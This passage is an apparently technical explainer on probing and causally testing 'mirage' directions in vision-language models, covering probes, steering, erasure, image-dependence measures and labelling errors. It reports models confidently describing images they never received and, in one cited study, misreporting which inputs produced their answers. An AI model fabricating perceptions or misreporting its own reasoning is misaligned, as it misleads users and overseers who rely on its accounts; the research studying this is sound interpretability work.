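# Testing whether probe directions drive behaviour in multimodal models when outputs do not show the behaviour

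## Background: what a model encodes, what it uses and what it shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information they carry. The network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers usually alter the relevant numbers while the network runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This is difficult when the behaviour does not show in the network's outputs.

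A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. In a hypothetical case, a user gives a VLM a chest X-ray and asks whether there is evidence of pneumonia. The model correctly answers yes and describes an opacity in the lower right lung. But a probe on the model's internals classifies the answer as a mirage, meaning that it reads as if it were based on the image although the model did not use it. A radiologist can confirm that the opacity is there and the answer is true, but this does not show whether the answer came from the image or from the phrasing of the question.

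A model can score well on an image benchmark using only the wording of the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the frontier multimodal models in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

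Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained probes to detect mirages in two open VLMs and got accuracies well above chance. They said they could not validate the probes causally, because a mirage that occurs with the image present cannot be observed in the output. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) later listed the same gap in a comparison of the two approaches. But testing by intervention may well not require the mirage to be visible in the output. The reason depends on roughly where in a VLM the information sits.

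### From image to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors to the language model's input format. The language model then processes them together with the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the converted patch vectors in the Qwen2.5-VL models as entering the context like the embedding of any other token (a word or a piece of one). The positions they occupy in the input sequence are called image tokens.

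In the models that Ben-Levi and colleagues studied, the image tokens come before the user's question, and attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. An activation at an image token therefore cannot depend on the question. Anything that concerns the question and the image jointly, such as whether an answer relied on the image, has to appear at the text positions. Consistent with this, Ben-Levi and colleagues detected no mirage signal in the vision encoder or the projector, neither of which receives the question.

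Inside the language model, each position holds one vector, and each layer updates it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other positions. The MLP step, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector without overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. According to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), the stream in Qwen3-VL-4B has 2,560 numbers per position and passes through 36 layers. Below, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one position. Because the stream is a sum, adding or subtracting a vector is a natural way to intervene on it.

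The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mechanism that injects features from several layers of the vision encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. An experimenter who edits the image tokens only before the first layer therefore leaves the later injections intact. One of the two models behind the main mirage results belongs to the Qwen3-VL family.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The printed answer omits most of this information, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 will usually print the same word as one that gives it 0.55.

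### The probe and its direction

A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

p(y=1|h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here y is the label (1 for a mirage, 0 otherwise), w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The vector w is the probe direction. The score rises as h moves along w and stays the same when h moves at right angles to it. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained such probes layer by layer, on activations averaged over many token positions.

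A probe's accuracy depends on the chosen threshold and on how common each class is. If 90 of 100 answers are mirages, a classifier that always outputs "mirage" is 90% accurate even though it can't tell mirages from other answers. A common alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A classifier that always gives the same output has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Barez and colleagues report that a probe detected a planted hidden behaviour in a language model with an AUROC above 0.99, and they treat this as successful detection that supports no causal claim.

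Logistic regression is the standard way to fit w. A simpler way to get a direction from labelled activations is to take the difference of class means, which is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative examples.

d = μ₁ − μ₀

The directions w and d need not be similar. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in x₁, and d points along (1, 0). Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on x₂ as on x₁, even though x₂ on its own contains no information about the class.

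This is because x₂ tends to be low when noise makes x₁ too high, so adding some of x₂ corrects the error.

| Score | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 0.65 | above 0.999 |

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a general formula for the weight on x₂ relative to x₁ in this set-up, −c·s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and c is the correlation. The size of this relative weight grows without limit as s₂ shrinks.

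This is exactly right for a classifier but misleading for an intervention. Suppose an experimenter tries to delete the class information by removing the component along w = (1, 2) from every data point. The class means still differ, and a new probe trained on what remains reaches an AUROC of about 0.97. Removing the component along d instead leaves only x₂, and no probe can then do better than chance.

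The same divergence occurs in real models. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that, when both classes share a covariance matrix Σ and data are unlimited, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d, which is d tilted to avoid noise. The paper then uses true and false statements about cities to find both directions in the language model LLaMA-2-13B, and adds each to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary to try to make the model label them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false statement like a true one, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although both kinds of probe classified such statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.58), so the size of the gap depends on the model. Still, an intervention along w may fail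 simply because w is the wrong vector to add.

### Decodable, used, visible

Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse when interpreting a probe result. The concept is decodable if a classifier can predict it from activations better than chance. The model uses the concept if its computation depends on that information, so that changing the information changes what the model does. The use is visible if somebody can recognise it from an output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a version of the second claim from the philosophical literature, Harding's criterion that a pattern of activations represents something for a task only if the system uses the information to perform that task.

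A probe can decode information from a model's activations even if the model does not use it. Suppose a VLM reports whether a bone in an X-ray is fractured. Each make of X-ray machine leaves a characteristic grain in the image, the encoder preserves that grain, and a probe on the residual stream predicts the manufacturer with 95% accuracy. If no later layer uses this information, scrambling it in every activation would not change any diagnosis.

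Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can recover information that a network's training task does not require. They trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, probes reached only 60 to 63% on networks that started from random word vectors. These were small networks of an older type, but the explanation probably also applies to VLMs, because their language models have already had a vast amount of training.

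There is also suggestive evidence from a VLM. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could identify the main object in a picture from LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens at layers throughout the language model. When they set all image tokens to zero at a layer after the twelfth, the model's descriptions stayed as coherent as before. This suggests that the information needed for the description had already reached the text positions, and that the image tokens were no longer needed in later layers, even though they still encoded the object. Coherence is a weak test, since a fluent description of the wrong object is also coherent. But shifting the image tokens towards a different object also had less effect in later layers, which supports the same interpretation.

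A model can also use a direction without that use showing in its output. In the pneumonia example, the value along one direction might determine how later layers compute the answer. If the value is high, they use the question's wording, which mentions fever and a productive cough, and if it is low, they use the image tokens. The model uses this direction, since changing the value replaces one computation with the other. But the X-ray does show pneumonia, so the answer is "yes" either way.

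If the model is asked the same question about an X-ray of healthy lungs, the route through the wording still gives "yes" but the route through the image gives "no", so flipping the switch changes the answer. The switch's effect, which was not visible in the output for the first image, is visible when the outputs for both images are compared. Asadi and colleagues propose a related diagnostic, which compares a model's answers with and without the image. If the distribution of answers hardly changes, the model was not relying on the image.

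### Necessity and sufficiency

The claim that a model uses a direction is imprecise, so experiments test whether the direction is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A direction is therefore necessary if the behaviour stops when activations no longer vary along it. In practice, researchers test a weaker form of sufficiency. They put the direction's component into a run that lacked it and check whether the behaviour appears while the rest of the network works normally. A positive result therefore shows that the direction is sufficient only in combination with whatever else was active in that run.

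A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If a model carries the same cue along two directions and either one is enough to trigger the behaviour, removing one leaves the behaviour unchanged. An experimenter who concluded from this that the model ignores that direction would be wrong.

Most tests use one of three interventions. Erasure removes the component of an activation that lies along a direction, which tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, which tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another, and can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which run supplies the replacement. All three require measuring the behaviour before and after the intervention,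 and in the pneumonia case the model may well answer "yes" both times.

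## Behaviours that a single output does not reveal

A mirage is easiest to recognise when the model received no image. If a user forgets to attach an X-ray and the model still describes an opacity in the lower right lung, anyone who reads the whole conversation can tell that the description did not come from an image. In the pneumonia example, the X-ray was attached, and the conversation does not show whether the model ignored it.

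### Mirages without an image

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage effect as an answer that describes visual input the model never received, without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a task it has otherwise understood, such as an extra object in a photograph the user sent. In a mirage, the false part is the premise that there is a photograph. The rest of the answer can be coherent and even correct, so checking its facts does not detect a mirage.

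To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays and licence plates. They sent the questions to frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no image and no system prompt. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. On average across the categories, the models gave confident visual descriptions more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with fitting anatomical detail. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in benchmark prompts, raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

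Gemini 3 Pro also invented diseases more often than normal findings when Asadi and colleagues asked it for diagnoses from missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. Heart attack and melanoma were among the common answers. However, the prompt stated that one image was attached, which pushed the model towards describing something.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones differ widely. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science, with and without the images. Overall, the models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld a concrete answer in 9.2% of cases.

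| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Missing image acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the missing image in 15% of cases, so OpenAI's newer models do so about three times as often. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3%. Not all the remaining responses are mirages in Phantom-0's sense, because some are empty or are guesses with a caveat, and the prompt asked for an answer.

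Whether a model refuses can also depend on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about several views of one scene, Gemma 4 31B refused 593 of 600 consistency and spatial questions when the images were missing, but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the two models used for the main mirage probes, refused none of the 1,300.

### How much the text gives away

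Asadi and colleagues also computed a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, the four models they tested kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were near the top.

These figures include lucky guesses. Guessing on yes/no questions is right half the time, so a model with 80% accuracy with images would get a mirage score of 62.5% just by guessing without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%. Guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the score to about 52%, so the text still accounts for around half of the model's accuracy above chance.

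Guessing distorts results more when researchers pool several models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that, for 61% of multiple-choice questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Five random guessers would have reached 70%, but the models often declined or returned nothing. On open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the share was 17.5%. Guessing also affects B-Clean, Asadi and colleagues' procedure for cleaning a benchmark, which deletes every question that any tested model answers correctly without its image. It removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks, and some of those deletions must have been due to luck.

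The text-only model that beat the radiologists is better evidence that text can be enough. It was a small version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, that Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions. The model could not take images as input, so its whole score came from text. But this does not show that a VLM with access to the X-rays ignores them.

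Results from current models suggest that VLMs use images on many questions. Han and colleagues tested 28 models on a benchmark from which experts had tried to remove questions answerable from text. Together, the models gave 11,102 correct answers with images and 6,570 without, or 59% as many. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 93.5% to 55.2%. Such drops show that the images mattered for some questions, but not which of the remaining correct answers relied on them.

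### Mirages with an image present

If a model gives the same correct answer with and without the image, it may have ignored the image when it was given one, or it may have read the image and reached the conclusion that the text already suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore treat their mirage labels, which come from comparing the two responses, as a proxy.

The less likely a correct answer is given the text alone, the more strongly it suggests that the model used the image. If a model correctly reads a seven-character licence plate, it almost certainly used the image, because it had almost no chance of guessing the plate from the question. A "yes" to the pneumonia question is very little evidence of this, because the model was likely to say "yes" without using the image.

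A model's written explanation gives limited evidence of whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with images and those they wrote without them. When a model reached its answer through a cue in the wording, it often did not mention the cue and instead described an image that would support the answer. If an explanation contains a detail that the text does not predict, such as the position of a pacemaker wire, that is evidence that the model used the image for that detail, but not that the diagnosis depended on it.

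Asking the model directly is also unreliable. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked for its answer and the answer it would give with both. Then they supplied the missing input. On the film task, the answer changed in 70.1% of cases in the median setting, while the median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% on any task. The actual rate exceeded the predicted rate in 78 of 80 settings.

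When the models had both inputs, they also misreported which they had used. For 48.8% of films, they claimed that the plot summary alone would have produced their answer and that the poster alone would not. In actual runs, this held for 25.5%. Prompt wording affects such results. When Javadov and colleagues removed a sentence telling two of the models that it was normal to repeat their answer, the median predicted rate of change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. But under four alternative wordings, the models still underestimated the actual rate in 52 of 64 settings.

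### Measuring image dependence

Javadov and colleagues could grade these claims because they ran the model again with different inputs. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* turns the same idea into a formal measure, which the paper calls grounding and which is called image dependence below:

G = E[ KL( p(·|Q,V) ‖ p(·|Q,V′) ) ]

Here Q is a question, V is an image that goes with it, and V′ is a second image drawn independently from those that go with the same question. The model's probabilities over answers are p(·|Q,V), and E is the average over questions and pairs of images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

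KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / r(a) )

The sum runs over all answers a. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if p favours answers that r makes improbable. G is therefore zero exactly when changing the image does not change the answer distribution.

Comparing answers with and without an image is a slightly different test. A model might detect that an image is missing and give less definite answers, yet give the same answer to every real X-ray. Removing the image would then change its answers, but G would be zero.

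The paper uses G to explain why training might produce a model that ignores images. Such models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p(A|Q,V), where A is the correct answer. For any given input, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. A model that uses the image can match the frequencies for each question and image together, and its loss is then H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty (entropy) about the answer that remains once both are known. A model with G = 0 can at best match the frequencies for the question alone, with a loss of H(A|Q). The difference is

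H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

Conditional mutual information measures how much the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the text nearly determines the answer, the image adds little, and a model that ignores the image can have almost the lowest possible loss.

Suppose that 90% of the X-rays that come with a certain pneumonia question show pneumonia, and that a perfect reader can always tell from the X-ray. The image then removes all the remaining uncertainty, so

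I(A;V|Q) = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

in natural-log units (nats). For a question that the text leaves at 50:50, the figure would be 0.693. The table compares a model that ignores the X-ray with one that reads it and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. (With a probability of exactly 1, G would be infinite.)

| Model | Accuracy | Loss | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the X-ray | 100% | 0.010 | 0.81 |
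| Always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 | 0 |

The value 0.81 is the product of two factors. Two randomly chosen X-rays require different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and when they do, the divergence is 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.50.

Most of the penalty for ignoring the image comes from rare cases. The second model's loss is 0.105 on an X-ray with pneumonia and 2.303 on one without, so the tenth of X-rays without pneumonia produces 71% of its total loss. If the text predicted the answer 99% of the time, the average loss would fall to 0.056, and training would do even less to make the model use the image.

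The proposition describes the best achievable losses but does not show that training produces a model that ignores the image. To reach that conclusion, the paper also hypothesises that extensive pretraining on text gives the language model a head start over the visual pathway. Because G is an average, a model can have a high G and still ignore the image on a third of the questions. Labelling a single response a mirage therefore requires a comparison for that question.

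### Relations between runs and internal states

Saying that a model ignored an image means that it would have answered the same way in other runs with a different image. Researchers can test this by changing the image and running the model repeatedly, without looking at its activations.

Other hidden behaviours are states inside a single run, such as a model's internal belief that it is being tested. Mirages are another example. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that they come in two kinds. In a textual-bias mirage, the model answers from the wording of the question. In a spurious-image mirage, it answers from an internal representation it has formed of visual content that nobody supplied. The answer is independent of the real image in both kinds, so G is zero for both and the printed answers may be identical.

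A second proposition in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* shows why behaviour alone can't settle which kind of mirage occurred. Standard training data contain no questions with missing images, so the loss does not constrain what a model does with them. The paper supposes that the model averages over the images v that its training makes likely for the question:

p(a|q,∅) = ∫ p(a|q,v) p̂(v|q) dv

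The left side is the probability of answer a when there is no image, and p̂(v|q) is the learned probability of image v given question q. If one kind of image has most of this probability, the model answers as though it had seen a typical image of that kind. But a network could also learn the averaged answer directly from the text, without representing any image, and its outputs would be the same.

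Asadi and colleagues report a result that may reflect an internal difference. They gave GPT-5.1 questions without the images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image had been removed and that the model should guess. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, the model did better without the note in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Neither condition included an image, so access to one can't explain the gap. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present, but they call this account inferential because they did not identify the mechanism directly. The note may simply have made the model more cautious, and the comparison covers only one model.

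Testing whether a model has imagined an image requires intervening on its activations. If the model represents an opacity in the right lung and answers from that representation, replacing it with a representation of an opacity in the left lung should change the description, even with the same input. If the model answers from the wording alone, it has no such representation to replace.

Mirage probes are trained on labels that come from comparing runs, but a probe takes activations from a single run as input. A probe direction may therefore track a state that often occurs when the model ignores the image but doesn't cause the model to ignore it. To test whether the direction controls image use, an experimenter has to intervene on it and check whether the model's dependence on the image changes. This check requires at least two images, such as the diseased and healthy X-rays in the earlier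 example.

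## Labelling examples of a behaviour nobody can see

To train a mirage probe, researchers need responses already labelled as mirages or non-mirages. Nobody can tell from a single response whether the model used the image, so every labelling method relies on an observable proxy for image use, and the probe can only learn to predict that proxy.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Ben-Levi and colleagues run the model twice on each question, once with the image and once without it. They then label the response with the image as follows:

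- It is a mirage if both responses give the same answer and the cosine similarity of their word counts is above 0.7.
- It is a non-mirage if the response without the image says that the image is missing or that the question is unanswerable without it. Regular expressions, which search for set patterns of text, detect such statements.
- It is ambiguous if the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer, or used different words, with it. They leave these responses out.

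The cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b list how often each word occurs in the two responses. It is 1 if the responses use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Suppose the model writes "Yes, there is an opacity in the right lower lung" with the X-ray and "Yes, there is an opacity in the left upper lung" without it. The sentences share eight of their ten words, so the similarity is 0.8 and the response counts as a mirage. But the location changed when the X-ray was added, which suggests that the X-ray had an effect.

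Text similarity also depends on how much a model writes. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, compared answers to 400 medical questions before and after shuffling the patches of each image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same final answer to 51.8% of the questions, but its full output was identical for only 0.3%, because long explanations rarely repeat word for word. A fine-tuned version that writes short answers gave the same final answer to 69.8% and identical output for 61.5%. Identical output is a much stricter test than a similarity of 0.7, but a fixed threshold probably still moves more same-answer cases into the ambiguous class when a model writes longer answers.

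Ben-Levi and colleagues tried two other schemes. In one, they counted the ambiguous responses as mirages. In the other, they took their non-mirages from B-Clean, so that a question counted as safe if models could not answer it correctly without the image. Both schemes lowered probe accuracy substantially, and the team kept the original rule. Higher probe accuracy is a weak reason to prefer a set of labels, because labels can be easy to predict from activations and still be wrong.

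A better reason to reject B-Clean as a source of labels is that it treats a confident wrong answer as safe. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, when given images, answered 61.5% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, correctly. On the questions that survived B-Clean it scored 15.4%, while random guessing among five options would score 20%. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers would score zero on these questions, because it had got all of them wrong without images. GPT-5.1 may therefore have repeated many of its image-free errors when shown the images, although questions with tempting wrong options could also produce such a score. The B-Clean criterion would label all these responses non-mirages.

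Under the rule that Ben-Levi and colleagues kept, a model yields non-mirages only if it sometimes declines to answer without an image. GLM-4.6-flash declined too rarely on three of the four benchmarks, so they dropped that model. They also dropped MicroVQA, which produced too few non-mirages with every model. This left Qwen3-VL-32B and Ovis2.5-2B, a small VLM, on three benchmarks: VQA-RAD (radiology), MMMU-Pro (college subjects) and MedXpertQA (expert medicine). The classes can still be very uneven. In one count, only 239 of 3,208 labelled VQA-RAD examples were non-mirages.

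### Pairs of paraphrases

Mirages and non-mirages often come from different kinds of question, so a probe could separate them by topic. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question that kept its meaning and added no information. The VLM answered all five versions with and without the image. If the five responses included both a mirage and a non-mirage, the researchers stored one of each as a contrastive pair, with at most one pair per question. Each pair shares the same image and almost the same question. The method gave 738 examples for Qwen3-VL-32B and 164 for Ovis2.5-2B, of which only 18 came from MedXpertQA.

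Pairing controls for the question but not for its wording. Suppose that, without an image, the model answers "yes" to "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" but declines to answer "Does this image show evidence of pneumonia?", because the words "this image" make the missing image more obvious. With the X-ray attached, it might process both versions the same way. The two responses would still get different labels, and a probe could predict the labels by detecting the words "this image".

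### How a label can be wrong

Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may mislabel some examples but do not estimate how many. The table below is an analysis of the possible cases and contains no measurements.

| Label | The model did not use the X-ray | The model used the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Correct: it answers "yes" from the wording in both runs | Wrong: it reads the X-ray and finds the pneumonia it would have guessed |
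| Non-mirage | Wrong: it declines without an image, but answers from the wording when it has one | Correct: it declines without an image and reads the one it has |

The error in the top right can be very common. In the earlier example, 90% of the X-rays that come with a question show pneumonia. A model that reads every X-ray correctly, but guesses "yes" when it isn't given one, gives the same answer with and without the X-ray in 90% of cases. If the wording is similar enough, all of these count as mirages, and the other 10% are ambiguous. None of the responses count as non-mirages, even though the model used the X-ray every time it was given one.

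The rule therefore discards responses in which adding the image changed the answer, which are often the best evidence of image use. Ben-Levi and colleagues exclude them because any image might have triggered a different mirage. Running the question with several X-rays would help separate image use from this effect.

Answers can also agree by chance. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reduces this problem by blurring the image in seven steps and requiring the same answer at every step. On a yes/no question, one random guess would match the original answer with probability 1/2, but seven independent guesses would all match it with probability 1/128. On RePOPE, a benchmark about which objects are in a picture, about half the answers stayed the same through all seven steps, and over 90% of those were correct. But the test does not remove the error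 in the top right, because a model still passes if it reads the sharp image and then falls back on the same answer once the image is too blurred to use.

A model may also change internally without changing its answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that a VLM's prediction can stay the same after its internal support for the correct answer has weakened substantially.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives direct evidence that the error in the bottom left is possible. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about valid images and to decline when the image was blank. The model then declined on every blank image, but when given a wrong image, it answered 91.6% of questions as if the image supported them. The rate for wrong images was similar, about 95%, after fine-tuning on valid images alone, so learning to decline on blank images had hardly changed how the model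 treated wrong ones. The case is artificial, but it shows that a model's refusal without an image is weak evidence of what it does when it has one.

Whether a model declines to answer also depends on whether the experimenter removes the image or covers it with noise. *Seeing without Looking* gave models an "unknown" option. Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when there was no image, but chose it for 81% of questions when heavy noise covered the image. The same response could therefore count as a mirage in an experiment that removes the image but not in one that uses noise.

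### What wrong labels do to a probe

Suppose that half the examples are mirages, that a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the probe's own. If the probe's true accuracy is a, its accuracy against the labels is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a probe with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a perfect probe scores 0.80. A probe that scores above 0.80 has learned to predict some of the label errors.

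Random errors lower the score but leave the direction intact. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the examples labelled as mirages are 80% mirages, and the examples labelled as non-mirages are 20% mirages. The difference between their mean activations is on average

0.8d − 0.2d = 0.6d

where d is the difference that correct labels would give. The vector is shorter but points the same way. Because the signal shrinks and the noise does not, an experimenter needs about 2.8 times as many examples (1/0.6²) to estimate the direction equally well.

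Errors that depend on the question are more harmful. Suppose half the questions are predictable from their text and mirages are equally common on both kinds. On predictable questions, 40% of the responses that used the image are labelled mirages, because the image confirmed the guess. On unpredictable questions, 40% of the mirages are labelled non-mirages, because the model declined to answer without the image. A fifth of all labels are still wrong, but the two classes now also differ in how predictable their questions are.

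| Label errors | Mirages among labelled mirages / non-mirages | Predictable questions among labelled mirages / non-mirages | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | d |
| Random, 20% | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 0.6d |
| Linked to predictability, 20% | 80% / 20% | 70% / 30% | 0.6d + 0.4q |

Here q is the difference in mean activation between unpredictable and predictable questions, and the calculation assumes that the two effects add up. If d and q are perpendicular and equally long, the learned direction is 34° away from d. If q is twice as long as d, the learned direction is 53° away from d and closer to q. Collecting more data does not fix this, because the learned direction is wrong on average. Steering along it would partly change how the model represents the question's predictability, and an experimenter could mistake the result for control over image use.

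Contrastive pairs largely remove this problem, since both members of a pair ask the same question and q cancels out. But choosing pairs whose labels differ also favours pairs in which one label is wrong. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong at random, and that rewording a question actually changes whether the model uses the image 10% of the time. Two versions of a question then get different labels 36% of the time. Both labels are right in only 18% of these pairs, and 42% of the labels in these pairs are wrong. Errors on versions of the same question probably tend to occur together, which would lower the 42%, but the error rate in the pairs can still be well above the rate in the full data.

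### Judging the question

Researchers can also label questions without looking at the VLM's responses. Ben-Levi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether a human could answer each question from its text alone. They compared its judgements with the mirage labels, and also with a measure of their own, the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

PHI(Q) = log p(a\*|Q) − log p(a\*|Q∅)

Here a\* is the correct answer, Q is the question without its image, and Q∅ is the empty prompt "What is the answer?". PHI is positive if the question's text makes the correct answer more likely. If the empty prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the pneumonia question raises it to 0.9, PHI is ln 3, or about 1.1.

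| Benchmark | Mirages on questions judged to need the image | Non-mirages on questions judged to need the image | Mean PHI (Ovis2.5-2B) | Correlation of PHI with the mirage label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 98% | 99% | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| MMMU-Pro | 58% | 99% | 1.20 | −0.23 |
| MedXpertQA | 50% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.14 |

They take this as support for their two kinds of mirage. On VQA-RAD, mirages are common even though the text helps little with answering, which suggests spurious images. On the other benchmarks, the answer can often be inferred from the text, so textual bias could play a larger part.

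The same counts show how strongly the mirage label can be tied to the type of question. A classifier using only GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether a question needs the image could output "non-mirage" when it does and "mirage" when it doesn't. With equal numbers of both classes, this classifier would be right 71% of the time on MMMU-Pro and 72% on MedXpertQA without any access to the VLM, but no better than chance on VQA-RAD. The labels may still be correct, since a model may really ignore images more often when the text is enough. But a probe trained on unpaired examples from MMMU-Pro could score well by detecting the type of question.

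PHI tracks only the correct answer, so text that pushes a model towards a wrong answer lowers it. If the X-ray shows healthy lungs and the pneumonia question cuts the probability of "no" from 0.3 to 0.1, PHI is −1.1, although the text influences the model just as much as before. This may explain the negative correlation on MMMU-Pro. If text-based mirages were common there and PHI measured reliance on text, the correlation should be positive. The answer format may also affect PHI. A multiple-choice question lists its options, which makes "B" a more likely reply than after the empty prompt, even if the model uses nothing else in the question. That would raise PHI on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, which are multiple-choice, relative to VQA-RAD.

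Neither measure can label a single response, because a model may ignore the image on a question that needs it or use the image on a question that doesn't. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained some probes only on questions judged to need the image and others only on the rest, but this did not make the classes easier to separate.

### Showing the same question with four images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* instead makes the image wrong on purpose. It pairs each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. The experimenters know which inputs are invalid because they built them, so they only have to judge how the model responds.

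They use GPT-5.5 as the judge. It receives the question, the type of image, a short caption of the image that the model saw, and the response. It then answers up to four questions:

1. Does the response give a substantive answer?
2. Does it say that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that it does not allow an answer?
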